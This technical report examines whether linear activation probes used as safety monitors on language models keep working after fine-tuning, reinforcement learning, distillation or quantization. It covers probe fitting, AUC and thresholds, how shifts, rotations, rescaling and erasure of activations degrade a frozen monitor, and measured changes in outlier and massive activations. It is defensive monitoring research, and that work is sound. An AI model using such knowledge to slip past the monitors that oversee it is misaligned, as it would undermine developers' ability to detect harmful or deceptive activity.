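# Whether activation monitors survive the geometric changes that fine-tuning induces

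## What an activation monitor reads and how a model can change beneath it

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a large language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes between taking in a text and producing the next word. It flags content that matters for safety, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, a deceptive answer or a passport number in a prompt. Developers use such monitors mainly because they read activations the model has to compute anyway, and so add little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that they use about a million times less computation than a medium-sized language model doing the same job. Google runs monitors of this kind in user-facing versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues,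 2026).

A monitor is fitted to one particular model. Developers usually go on to change that model by fine-tuning it on new data, training it further with reinforcement learning, or compressing it to save memory. Any of these changes can shift the activations that the monitor reads, while the monitor stays the same.

### From a prompt to a score

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, write the step as

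h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}),

where h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ, and F_ℓ stands for the layer's attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward part. The running sum is the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes it as the transformer's main communication channel, and most probes read there. In Llama-3.3-70B, the model that McKenzie and colleagues monitored, the stream carries 8,192 numbers per token through 80 layers. An activation x is one such vector: the state of the stream at one layer and one token.

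Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a weight change in layer 10 feeds into every later state and can disturb a probe that reads at layer 31. A change in layer 50 can't affect that probe as long as the text is the same.

The classifier inside the monitor is the probe. It is usually linear, which means that it computes

score = w·x + b,

a weighted sum of the d numbers plus a constant. To fit one, researchers need labelled prompts. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 8,000 of them, half describing high-stakes situations and half low-stakes ones, ran them through the model and recorded the activations. They chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, that is, by fitting on part of the data and scoring on the rest. Middle layers are a common choice; a layer sweep in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) put the best ones in the middle-to-late range for two small Llama models.

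Monitors also differ in which tokens they read. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, reads the last token of the formatted prompt. To tell true statements from false ones, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, read the punctuation mark at the end of each statement, because the activation over the last word sometimes reflected mostly the word itself. Other probes average over all tokens, which works badly on long inputs because it dilutes the signal from a short dangerous passage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, therefore score every token, smooth the scores with a moving average and take the maximum.

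Many pipelines also standardise the activations first, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. These means and deviations come from the original model and become part of the probe. If m and s are the stored means and deviations, standardising is the same as applying weights w/s and the constant b − w·(m/s) to the raw activation. If a coordinate's mean later shifts, the probe will still standardise it with the old values.

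There are two usual ways to find w. Logistic regression passes the score through σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps it to a value between 0 and 1, and adjusts w and b until the results fit the labels as well as possible. The difference-of-means method sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones, which requires no optimisation. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) places the boundary at the midpoint between the two class means along that direction.

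Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference of means to logistic regression. They argue that if an unrelated feature overlaps with the direction that encodes truth, logistic regression tilts w away from that direction to cancel the interference. In their tests, the difference of means classified about as well, and its direction had more causal influence on the model's output. However, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that for some concepts logistic regression recovered a signal that the difference of means largely missed. The choice also matters when the model is updated, because two probes that are equally accurate on the original model can point in different directions, and the same change in the activations may reduce their accuracy by different amounts.

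### From a score to an alarm

A probe becomes a monitor once it has a threshold τ. In Kramár and colleagues' system, a prompt triggers a safety measure when its score after σ exceeds τ. They choose τ on validation data to minimise a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic.

In a toy example, a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 scores four harmful prompts and five harmless ones, and an update to the model then halves every score.

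| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | AUC | Recall at 0.5 | False-positive rate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.85 | 75% | 20% |
| After the update | 0.45, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 | 0.35, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.85 | 0% | 0% |

AUC (also AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Here the harmful prompt scores higher in 17 of the 20 positive-negative pairs, so the AUC is 0.85. Random guessing would give 0.5. AUC depends on the order of the scores and not on the threshold, so halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though the monitor now flags nothing at its old threshold.

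Recall is the share of positives that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags by mistake. Moving the threshold can improve one at the expense of the other, so researchers report recall at a fixed false-positive rate. If the toy monitor were allowed no false alarms on these nine prompts, its threshold before the update would have to be 0.7 and its recall would fall to 50%. In practice the rate has to be low because nearly all traffic is harmless, and a 1% rate on a million harmless prompts produces 10,000 false alarms. A monitor can have a respectable AUC and still perform poorly at low false-positive rates. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUC of about 0.92 on test data but caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, while the best language-model monitor in their comparison caught 55%. Cunningham and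 colleagues distrust plain AUC for this reason and average performance over false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, spaced logarithmically to give the low end more weight.

A monitor is calibrated if its scores can be used as probabilities. Of a hundred prompts that score about 0.8, roughly eighty should be harmful. If an update halves the scores, those prompts score about 0.4 while roughly eighty of them are still harmful, a gap of 0.4. Expected calibration error averages such gaps over the range of scores. Probes can be miscalibrated even before an update. For example, those of McKenzie and colleagues mostly underestimated the stakes relative to GPT-4o's labels.

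### How developers change a model

In this report, "base model" means the model the probe was fitted on, even if that model had already been trained to follow instructions. A "successor" is any model made from the base model.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on prompts paired with desired answers, raising the probability the model assigns to each successive answer token. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the network.

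LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the existing weight matrices and learns a small correction to add to them. A matrix W becomes W + BA, where A and B are thin matrices whose inner dimension, the rank, is small. Duan uses rank 16, which for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The correction can still have a large effect, because it can push many activations in the same direction. Merged LoRA permanently adds BA into W, which gives the same model up to rounding. QLoRA first compresses the base weights, typically to four bits each, then trains A and B on top of the compressed model.

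Preference training starts from comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and instead raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

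Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards replaces human preference with a test that a program can run, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether code passes its unit tests. The model produces several answers per problem, and training favours those that beat the group's average. Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026) use eight answers per problem in the main experiments of *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*. They write that supervised fine-tuning spreads probability over everything in the demonstrations, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates it on answers that earn a high reward.

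Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher, either by matching the teacher's probabilities for each next token or by learning from texts the teacher wrote. A probe trained on the teacher does not work on a student with a narrower residual stream, because w and x have different numbers of entries. Even at equal width, there is no reason to expect the two models' coordinates to match unless the student started from the teacher's weights.

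Quantization stores the weights, and in some schemes the activations, with fewer bits, commonly eight or four instead of sixteen. The goal is to use less memory while computing nearly the same function.

### Uneven activations

Three terms describe how activations are spread unevenly through their space. The broadest is anisotropy, the concentration of activations along a few directions. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, measure it by drawing random pairs of activations and averaging their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. An even spread in thousands of dimensions gives an average near 0, but the average was at least 0.2 in every layer of the speech models that Godey and colleagues tested.

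A high cosine similarity between activations can have several causes. All activations may share a common offset from the origin, in which case subtracting the mean removes most of the effect. A few coordinates may also be very large. Suppose two vectors of 4,096 numbers both have the value 100 in one coordinate and unrelated random values of about size 1 in the rest. Their cosine similarity is roughly 10,000/14,095, or 0.71, because of that one coordinate. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found something similar in real models. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a handful of directions accounts for nearly all the variance, and this concentration coincides with unusually large coordinates.

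An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the residual stream whose values are unusually large across many tokens. The threshold for "unusually large" varies between papers. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) requires a coordinate to rank among the top 1% of absolute values in its layer on at least half of all inputs. By that rule, the paper found between 4 and 36 outlier dimensions in the last layers of eight models, each with several thousand coordinates. Jha and colleagues instead select coordinates whose average has an absolute value far above the median, which picks out about 5% of coordinates in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Removing these coordinates raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10 to over a million, while removing equally many random ones raised it to 35.

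A massive activation is an extremely large single value at a fixed coordinate, on a few tokens such as the first one. "Activation" here means one number rather than the usual whole vector. Sun and colleagues require a magnitude above 100 and around 1,000 times the median or more. The largest in LLaMA2-7B was 2,622, compared with a median of 0.2. In that model, massive activations occur at only two coordinates, on the starting token and on the first full stop or line break. Their values barely vary with the input, and the model depends on them, since setting four of them to zero ruined its predictions, while fixing them at their average values did no harm. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* that 20 of 24 recent open checkpoints meet the same criterion.

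Papers do not always distinguish outlier dimensions from massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) introduces massive activations as extreme outlier features, whereas *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) calls the two distinct. The evidence favours separating them. Sun and colleagues applied an older definition of outlier features to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B and found 10 and 25 such features, respectively, none of which shared a coordinate with a massive activation. Some selection rules may still mix the two, because a value of 2,600 on one token in a thousand adds 2.6 to that coordinate's average, a large increase when typical values are near 0.2.

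Outlier dimensions put large values in nearly every vector a probe reads, but a massive activation on the first token reaches a probe only if the probe reads that token or averages over the whole prompt.

### The same prompts, the same probe, a changed model

To test whether a probe survives an update, we replace the base model with its successor and keep the prompts, their labels, the layer and the token position the same. We also keep w and b unchanged, which makes the probe a frozen probe. Duan measures how well the probe still separates the two classes as its AUC on the successor minus its AUC on the base model, over identical held-out prompts. Drift is the movement of the activations for the same inputs, and a frozen probe that has lost accuracy because of drift is stale.

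A change in the model is a different problem from a change in the prompts. Probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones even though the model had not changed. Updating a model can also change some of the labels. A request for malware is harmful whichever model receives it, but whether an answer is deceptive depends on the model that wrote it. For deception, experimenters therefore have to relabel the answers or feed both models the same fixed transcripts.

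An update can have three outcomes: the probe still works, the signal has moved, or the signal is gone. If the signal has moved, the updated model's activations still separate harmful from harmless prompts, but along a direction or at an offset that the old w and b do not fit. The halved scores in the table are a mild case of a moved signal, though the probe would appear to work if measured by AUC alone.

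Researchers fit a new probe on labeled activations from the fine-tuned model to tell whether the signal moved or was lost. Suppose the original probe had an AUC of 0.95 on the base model and, left unchanged, gets 0.70 on the fine-tuned model. If a new probe reaches 0.94, the signal has moved but almost all of it is still recoverable. If the new probe also reaches only 0.70, refitting the same kind of probe at that layer will not help.

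Neither success nor failure of a fresh linear probe is fully conclusive. With 400 training examples in more than 2,000 dimensions, as in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, a linear probe can fit its training data perfectly, so only its accuracy on held-out prompts is informative. Even a probe that does well on those prompts may be using another feature that correlates with the labels. Li and Subramani guard against memorisation by training a second probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the first's. If a fresh linear probe fails, that rules out only a linear signal at one layer and one token position. A small neural network might still find the distinction there, or a linear probe might find it a few layers away.

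## Which geometric changes a linear probe can survive

Suppose an update moves the activation for some prompt from x to x + Δ. A frozen probe now computes

w·(x + Δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·Δ.

If fine-tuning moves an activation by Δ, the probe's score changes by w·Δ, which depends only on how far the activation has moved along w. If Δ is perpendicular to w, the score stays the same, however large the movement. A residual stream of 4,096 numbers has 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to w, so a movement in a random direction typically has only a small component along w. For a movement of length 64, that component is typically about 64/√4,096 = 1. But fine-tuning doesn't move activations at random, and training on harmful requests may well move them along the direction a harmfulness probe measures.

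### Shifts along the probe's direction

If the update adds the same vector t to every activation, every score changes by w·t and the AUC stays the same. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores also preserves the AUC, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*.

The old threshold can still fail badly. Suppose harmless prompts score −1 on average and harmful ones +1, both classes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. The monitor then catches 84% of harmful prompts and flags 16% of harmless ones. Shifting every score by −1 moves the averages to −2 and 0, which cuts recall to 50% and the false-positive rate to 2%. A shift of +1 raises recall to 98% and the false-positive rate to 50%. The AUC is 0.92 in all three cases. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a case in which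 fine-tuning moved harmful samples across a frozen probe's boundary while the two classes stayed separable. Recalibration corrects a pure shift by resetting the threshold or the scale of the scores while keeping w.

A shift in scores is sure to preserve the AUC only if it is the same for every prompt. Suppose half the prompts in each class contain computer code, and the update lowers the scores of those prompts by 2. Among prompts with code, a harmful prompt still outranks a harmless one with probability 0.92, as it does among prompts without code. But a harmful prompt with code now outranks a harmless prompt without code only half the time, and a harmful prompt without code almost always outranks a harmless prompt with code. The overall AUC is a weighted average over such pairings, as He and colleagues show. The four pairings here have equal weight, so the AUC is the average of 0.92, 0.92,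 0.50 and 1.00, or about 0.84. Changing the threshold can restore the old performance only if prompts with and without code get separate thresholds.

### Rotations of evenly spread activations

To calculate how much a rotation degrades a probe, we need to measure how far apart the two classes are. We use d′ ("d-prime") from signal detection theory, which is the distance between the average scores of the two classes divided by the standard deviation within a class. In the example above, d′ is 2.

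Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, derives the AUC from d′. Draw one harmful and one harmless prompt at random. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the difference between the two scores is also normal, with mean d′σ and standard deviation σ√2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

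AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For d′ = 2 this gives Φ(1.41) = 0.92.

Now let δ be the vector from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and suppose that w points along δ in the base model. The update turns δ by an angle θ without changing its length. Measured along w, the distance between the class averages shrinks from |δ| to |δ| cos θ. If each class forms a round cloud, with the same spread in every direction, the spread along w doesn't change. The frozen probe therefore keeps a share cos θ of the separation that a fresh probe would get:

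d′(frozen) = cos θ · d′(fresh).

If d′ is 2 before the update, a 30° rotation reduces it to 1.73, with an AUC of 0.89, and a 60° rotation reduces it to 1, with an AUC of 0.76. At 90° the probe does no better than chance, and beyond 90° it ranks harmless prompts above harmful ones. The loss is larger at the low false-positive rates required for monitoring. If developers reset the threshold each time to allow 1% false positives, recall is 37% before the update, 28% after a 30° rotation and 9% after a 60° rotation. A probe trained after the update would recover the full separation in each case.

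Tsatsos measured rotations of 17° to 35° in released models. He uses the cos θ rule only as a reference point, because real activations don't vary equally in every direction.

### Rotations of unevenly spread activations

A two-coordinate example shows how badly the rule can fail. The coordinate x₁ carries the class signal, with class means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The coordinate x₂ carries no class signal but has 100 times the variance (a standard deviation of 10). The probe reads only x₁ and has an AUC of 0.92.

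An update then rotates all activations by 10° in the plane of these two coordinates. In terms of the old coordinates, the frozen probe now computes

cos 10° · x₁ + sin 10° · x₂ = 0.985 x₁ + 0.174 x₂.

The class averages are still 1.97 apart, nearly as far as before. But the variance within each class has risen from 1 to 0.97 + 3.02 = 3.99, because the score now includes some of x₂. The standard deviation is now 2.00, so d′ is 1.97/2.00 = 0.99 and the AUC is 0.76. The cos θ rule predicts almost no loss, with a d′ of 1.97 and an AUC of 0.92. In this case 10° lowers d′ about as much as 60° does with round clouds.

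Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, give the formula for clouds of any shape:

d′ = w·δ / √(w·Σw).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within a class, averaged over the two classes, and w·Σw is the variance of the scores. The AUC is still Φ(d′/√2) if the scores in each class are roughly normal, as they mostly were in the Llama and Qwen models the paper tested. The table applies the formula to the two-coordinate example with different spreads for x₂. The AUC before the rotation is 0.92 in every case.

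| Rotation | AUC if x₂ has standard deviation 0.1 | AUC if 1 (round clouds) | AUC if 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 30° | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 60° | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

When x₂ hardly varies, even a 60° rotation barely reduces the probe's performance. The probe picks up less of x₁, but that reduces the signal and noise from x₁ by the same factor, and x₂ adds little noise.

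The frozen probe's AUC also depends on whether the noise rotates with the signal. If the update rotated only the class difference δ by 10° and left the noise unchanged, no extra noise would enter the score, and the AUC would stay at 0.92 instead of falling to 0.76 as it does when both rotate.

If the activations share a common offset, a rotation can also shift every score by the same amount. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), which studied an earlier generation of transformers, found that the coordinates responsible for anisotropy have averages unusually far from zero. If x₂ in the example averaged 50, the 10° rotation would also add 50 × 0.174 = 8.7 to every score. At a threshold of 0, the monitor would flag practically every prompt, or practically none if the rotation went the other way. Recalibration would fix this shift but not the loss of AUC, which comes from the variance of x₂. A massive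 activation that leaks into the score should also mainly shift it, since its value barely depends on the input.

### Changes of scale on single coordinates

An update can also stretch some coordinates and leave others unchanged. If it multiplies coordinate j by a factor c_j, the frozen probe computes the sum of w_j c_j x_j, plus b. A probe with weights w_j c_j would compute the same value on the old activations, so the effective direction tilts towards the coordinates that grew.

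How much this lowers the AUC depends on how much class signal the stretched coordinates carry. Suppose two coordinates carry equal shares of the signal, the probe weights them equally, and the update multiplies one of them by 10. The effective direction tilts by 39°, and the AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.86. The loss is modest because the stretched coordinate carries signal as well as noise. Now suppose the stretched coordinate carries no class signal and has a tenth of the weight of the coordinate that does. It is harmless on the base model. But if its standard deviation grows from 1 to 30, it adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the probe's score, and the AUC drops to 0.67. An outlier dimension that grew during fine-tuning could lower the AUC in this way even if the probe gave it a small weight.

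Standardising with the base model's stored means and standard deviations doesn't protect a frozen probe from such changes. If a coordinate's mean rises from 10 to 16 and its standard deviation from 2 to 6, its standardised values will have a mean of 3 instead of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. Dividing by the stored standard deviation also magnifies small shifts in coordinates that varied little in the base model. If the stored standard deviation is 0.01, a shift of 0.05 becomes a shift of 5 standard deviations.

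Developers could recompute the means and deviations on the successor. This needs no labels. If the mix of prompts is unchanged, it exactly undoes any shift or stretch that acts on each coordinate separately, but it doesn't undo a rotation.

### Why the cosine between two directions can mislead

Researchers often summarise drift by the cosine between a direction in the base model and the matching direction in the fine-tuned model, but a single large coordinate can dominate this cosine. If two class-difference vectors both have the value 10 in one outlier coordinate, and their remaining parts are orthogonal and have length 1, the cosine is 100/101 ≈ 0.99. If the remaining parts are instead identical but the outlier's sign flips, the cosine is about −0.98.

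Raw cosines are unstable because large coordinates dominate them. Tsatsos computed the class difference on eight overlapping subsets of the same prompts, in both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a model distilled from it. The raw cosine between the two models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the subset. He therefore divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations, which stops the large coordinates from dominating and keeps both directions in the same units. The average cosine was then 0.82, with a 95% interval of ±0.007. Dividing each model's activations by its own standard deviations instead puts the two directions in slightly different units, but this changed the cosines by at most 0.013 at the layers he used.

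Cosines between probe weights have a further problem, which scaling each coordinate doesn't solve. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that the variance of their data in a Llama model was concentrated in fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. The thousands of remaining dimensions contribute to the cosine between two probes but hardly affect their scores. The paper instead weights the cosine by the covariance of the test data:

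cos_Σ(u, v) = u·Σv / √((u·Σu)(v·Σv)),

where Σ now covers both classes together. This is simply the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same prompts. In the 10° example, the ordinary cosine between the old and the new effective direction is 0.98, while the weighted one is 0.63.

The weighted cosine also predicts better in practice. When the researchers trained a probe on one truthfulness dataset and tested it on another, the weighted cosine between the two datasets' probes explained 98% of the variation in AUC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte later tried weighting by each coordinate's variance alone, ignoring correlations between coordinates. On a set of general language benchmarks, this reduced the share explained from 94% to 0.2%. The high-variance directions evidently don't line up with single coordinates, so dividing each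 coordinate by its standard deviation removes only part of the unevenness. Both papers changed the dataset and kept the model fixed, so their regressions don't test what happens when the model changes, although the algebra is the same.

A probe can also transfer well despite a low cosine. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) transferred probes between models from different families. On the task of separating hard from easy mathematics problems, the transferred probe had a cosine of only 0.13 with the target model's own probe, yet it kept about 95% of the above-chance AUC.

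### Why probes are least reliable in low-variance directions

Low-variance directions can matter after an update because a probe's weights there may be mostly estimation error. For normally distributed classes with a shared covariance matrix Σ and a difference δ between their means, the best linear direction is w = Σ⁻¹δ. In a direction with variance v, the weight is therefore the difference in means divided by v. With n training prompts per class, the estimated difference has a standard error of √(2v/n), so the weight has an error of about √(2/(nv)). For n = 200, this error is 0.01 when the variance is 100 and 1 when the variance is 0.01.

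Both errors do equally little harm on the base model. Each adds noise of about 0.1 to the score, which is the error multiplied by the standard deviation of its direction, so testing on the base model doesn't reveal the risk. But suppose an update raises the standard deviation of the quiet direction from 0.1 to 3. The erroneous weight of 1 then adds noise of 3. If the rest of the probe has d′ = 2, this noise lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.78.

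Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, limits such errors. The difference-of-means probe avoids them by not dividing by the variance. Alpman and Altun compared the two approaches by fitting each probe separately on each half of the training data. The two fits had a cosine similarity below 0.2 when the method relied heavily on dividing by the variance, and between 0.78 and 0.97 for the difference of means. High-variance directions also corresponded better across models than low-variance ones.

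This instability went along with worse transfer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a probe with almost no regularisation had an AUC of 0.85 on its own model and 0.60 on another. The difference of means scored 0.87 and 0.82 respectively. However, a logistic probe transferred better on one set of prompt-injection attacks. These tests compared separately trained models, after rotating their activations to match, so they can't show how large the difference would be after fine-tuning.

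### Erasure

Unlike the changes discussed so far, erasure leaves no signal that a new linear probe could find. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves that if the two classes have the same average activation, and only then, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. The result holds for every convex loss, including the one that logistic regression minimises.

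If an update acts as a linear map P followed by a shift, it turns the class difference δ into Pδ, so it erases the signal only if Pδ = 0. Rotations, shifts and rescalings by non-zero factors can't do this, because P is invertible in each case. To erase the signal, an update must collapse the direction of δ or move harmful and harmless prompts differently so that their averages coincide. An update can also weaken the signal without erasing it. If the class averages move from 2 to 0.5 standard deviations apart, the best linear probe has an AUC of 0.64, even after refitting.

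Classes with equal averages can still be distinguishable. If half the harmful prompts sit at −3 along some direction, half at +3, and all the harmless ones at 0, the averages are equal, but a nonlinear probe can separate the classes perfectly. He and colleagues point out that even a linear score can have an AUC other than 0.5. For example, four harmful prompts with scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3 have the same average as four harmless prompts that all score 0, yet the AUC is 0.75. An AUC above 0.5 from a frozen probe therefore doesn't prove that the class averages still differ.

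### Which changes a probe should tolerate

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) imagine two models that give identical outputs on every input. They reason that any property a probe can detect in one should also be detectable in the other, then ask how much the two models' activations can differ.

At the final layer, a model multiplies its state h by a readout matrix Λ to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Different states can give the same logits. For example, doubling one coordinate of h and halving the matching column of Λ leaves every logit unchanged. Lee and Kondor prove that, under mild conditions, if two models agree on every logit, one fixed affine map relates their states on all inputs, h′ = Mh + t, with M invertible. Suppose first that the readouts have no biases and the states have d coordinates. Pick d tokens whose rows are linearly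 independent in each readout matrix, and collect those rows into square matrices L for one model and L′ for the other. Equal logits mean that L′h′ = Lh for every input, so h′ = (L′)⁻¹L h, which gives M = (L′)⁻¹L and t = 0. If the readout also has a bias for each token, t can be nonzero.

For any linear probe on the first model, the probe with weights w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw and offset b′ = b − w′·t gives every input the same score on the second model. The original w and b generally don't, so two models with identical behaviour can need different probes. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a frozen probe will work there.

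Lee and Kondor use this to decide which types of probe are sound in principle. They require that a probe family have a fixed number of coefficients, contain all sums and multiples of its members, and still contain each member after any affine change of coordinates. The only families that qualify are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, which include linear probes as degree one. A probe restricted to a few hand-picked coordinates or products of coordinates doesn't qualify. In a test with 20 random affine maps, the converted quadratic probe reproduced its old scores to within about 10⁻¹¹, while a quadratic probe limited to its original 50 terms did far worse than always predicting the average.

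For a given set of probes, the requirement is weaker still. The two models need to correspond only in the directions that the probes read, just as a single frozen probe is unaffected by movement perpendicular to its direction.

These results don't carry over directly to a fine-tuned model with a monitor in its middle layers. The proof covers only the final layer, and Lee and Kondor say that middle layers may follow different or merely approximate rules. Fine-tuning is also meant to change the outputs. For models whose logits only nearly agree, the paper proves that the states are nearly related by a linear map, with a typical error of at most ε/σ₀, where ε is the typical disagreement in the logits and σ₀ is the smallest factor by which the second model's readout matrix stretches any direction. The guarantee is therefore weak when that matrix shrinks some directions almost to zero. If ε is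 0.1 and σ₀ is 0.01, for example, the bound allows an error of 10.

Similar output probabilities guarantee even less. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen and Marconato, 2025) proves that two models can have a very small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ, and still have dissimilar internal representations. This doesn't contradict the result about logits, because the logits of very unlikely tokens can differ greatly while adding almost nothing to the divergence.

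### Changes, symptoms and remedies

The table lists idealised cases, and an actual update may combine several of them. For example, in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), a rotation alone recovered about half of the drift, and full recovery also required a non-orthogonal correction in roughly 16 to 64 directions. "Realignment" means mapping the successor's activations back into the base model's coordinates so that the frozen probe can be used on them.

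| Change | Symptom in the frozen probe | AUC of a fresh linear probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement perpendicular to w | None | Same as before if the class signal along w is intact | None |
| Same shift for all prompts | Same AUC; recall and false positives rise or fall together | Same as before | Recalibration |
| Same positive scale factor for all activations | Same AUC; wrong probabilities and possibly a wrong threshold | Same as before | Recalibration |
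| Different shifts for different kinds of prompt | Lower overall AUC, but the same AUC within each kind | Same as before if it can tell the kinds apart; otherwise lower | Separate thresholds, or a fresh probe |
| Shift or stretch of single coordinates | Wrong threshold; lower AUC if noisy coordinates grow | Same as before | New means and standard deviations from the successor |
| Rotation or another invertible linear map | Lower AUC, depending on the variance that leaks into the score | Same as before | Realignment, or a fresh probe |
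| Partial or complete erasure | Lower AUC, usually near 0.5 if complete | Also lower; 0.5 if complete | Another layer or token position, a nonlinear probe, or another type of monitor |

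## Measured changes in anisotropy, outlier dimensions and massive activations after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Several research groups have compared real models before and after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, mostly to understand the training rather than to test monitors. Some tracked individual extreme activation values or the set of outlier coordinates. Others measured how evenly the activations spread across directions, or how the weights that produce them changed.

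### Massive activations mostly stay in place

Sun and colleagues compared the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B with those in the chat or instruction-tuned version of each model. Their values and positions stayed largely the same, except in Mixtral. Meta trained the LLaMA2 chat models with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so the massive activations in those two models persisted through both.

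Massive activations may also survive much longer training. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B both have them at coordinate 2,070, and Sun and colleagues infer from this that Mixtral's developers may have started from Mistral's weights.

These values may persist because the model uses them as a bias. They draw attention towards the tokens that carry them, and attention then adds a nearly constant vector to its output, much like a bias term. When Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model from scratch with explicit parameters for this bias, massive activations didn't develop. A model without such parameters relies on massive activations, so an update that removed them would raise the training loss sharply. Chen and colleagues found that most newer models still have them.

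In Mixtral, the massive activations on line breaks disappeared after instruction tuning. This could affect a monitor, because chat templates contain many line breaks. Suppose a coordinate held 1,000 on each line break in the base model, and the probe gives it a weight of 0.01. If the probe reads the activation at a line break, every score falls by 10, which recalibration can fix. If the probe averages over 100 tokens, the score falls by 0.1 for a prompt with one line break and by 1 for a prompt with ten. The shift depends on the prompt's formatting, so a single new threshold can't correct it.

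Formatting can also move massive activations without training. Adding a start-of-text token left their positions unchanged in the two LLaMA2 models, but in Mixtral some moved to the new token. Comparing a base model on plain text with a chat model on a full template therefore mixes the effects of training and the template.

### Supervised fine-tuning changes the set of outlier dimensions more than GRPO does

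Jha and colleagues studied which coordinates count as outliers before and after training. For each coordinate in a layer, they average the activation over all tokens of a calibration set and take the absolute value, v. They then compute the median m of these values across coordinates, and the median distance s of the values from m. A coordinate is an outlier if

v > m + 6s.

If the averages followed a normal distribution centred on zero, this rule would select about 0.2% of coordinates. Calibrated on 256 mathematics prompts, it selected 4.19% in the pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B and 4.36% after supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. These percentages correspond to about 64 and 67 of the 1,536 residual-stream coordinates in each layer.

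The model depended heavily on these coordinates even before fine-tuning. Setting them to zero raised the pretrained model's perplexity from 9 to 3.9 million and had a similar effect on the fine-tuned model. Zeroing the same number of other coordinates raised the pretrained model's perplexity only to 31. Zeroing large coordinates also shortens the activation vectors, so Jha and colleagues repeated the test with each vector rescaled to its original length. Perplexity still exceeded two million in both models.

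To compare training methods, the paper trains one copy of a pretrained model with supervised fine-tuning and another with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against the average of its group. It measures the change in the set of outlier coordinates as the square root of the number that joined or left. If 10 coordinates leave and 13 join, for example, the distance is √23, or about 4.8, even though the set has grown by only three. The distance was larger after supervised fine-tuning than after GRPO, which the paper shows in a plot without a table of values.

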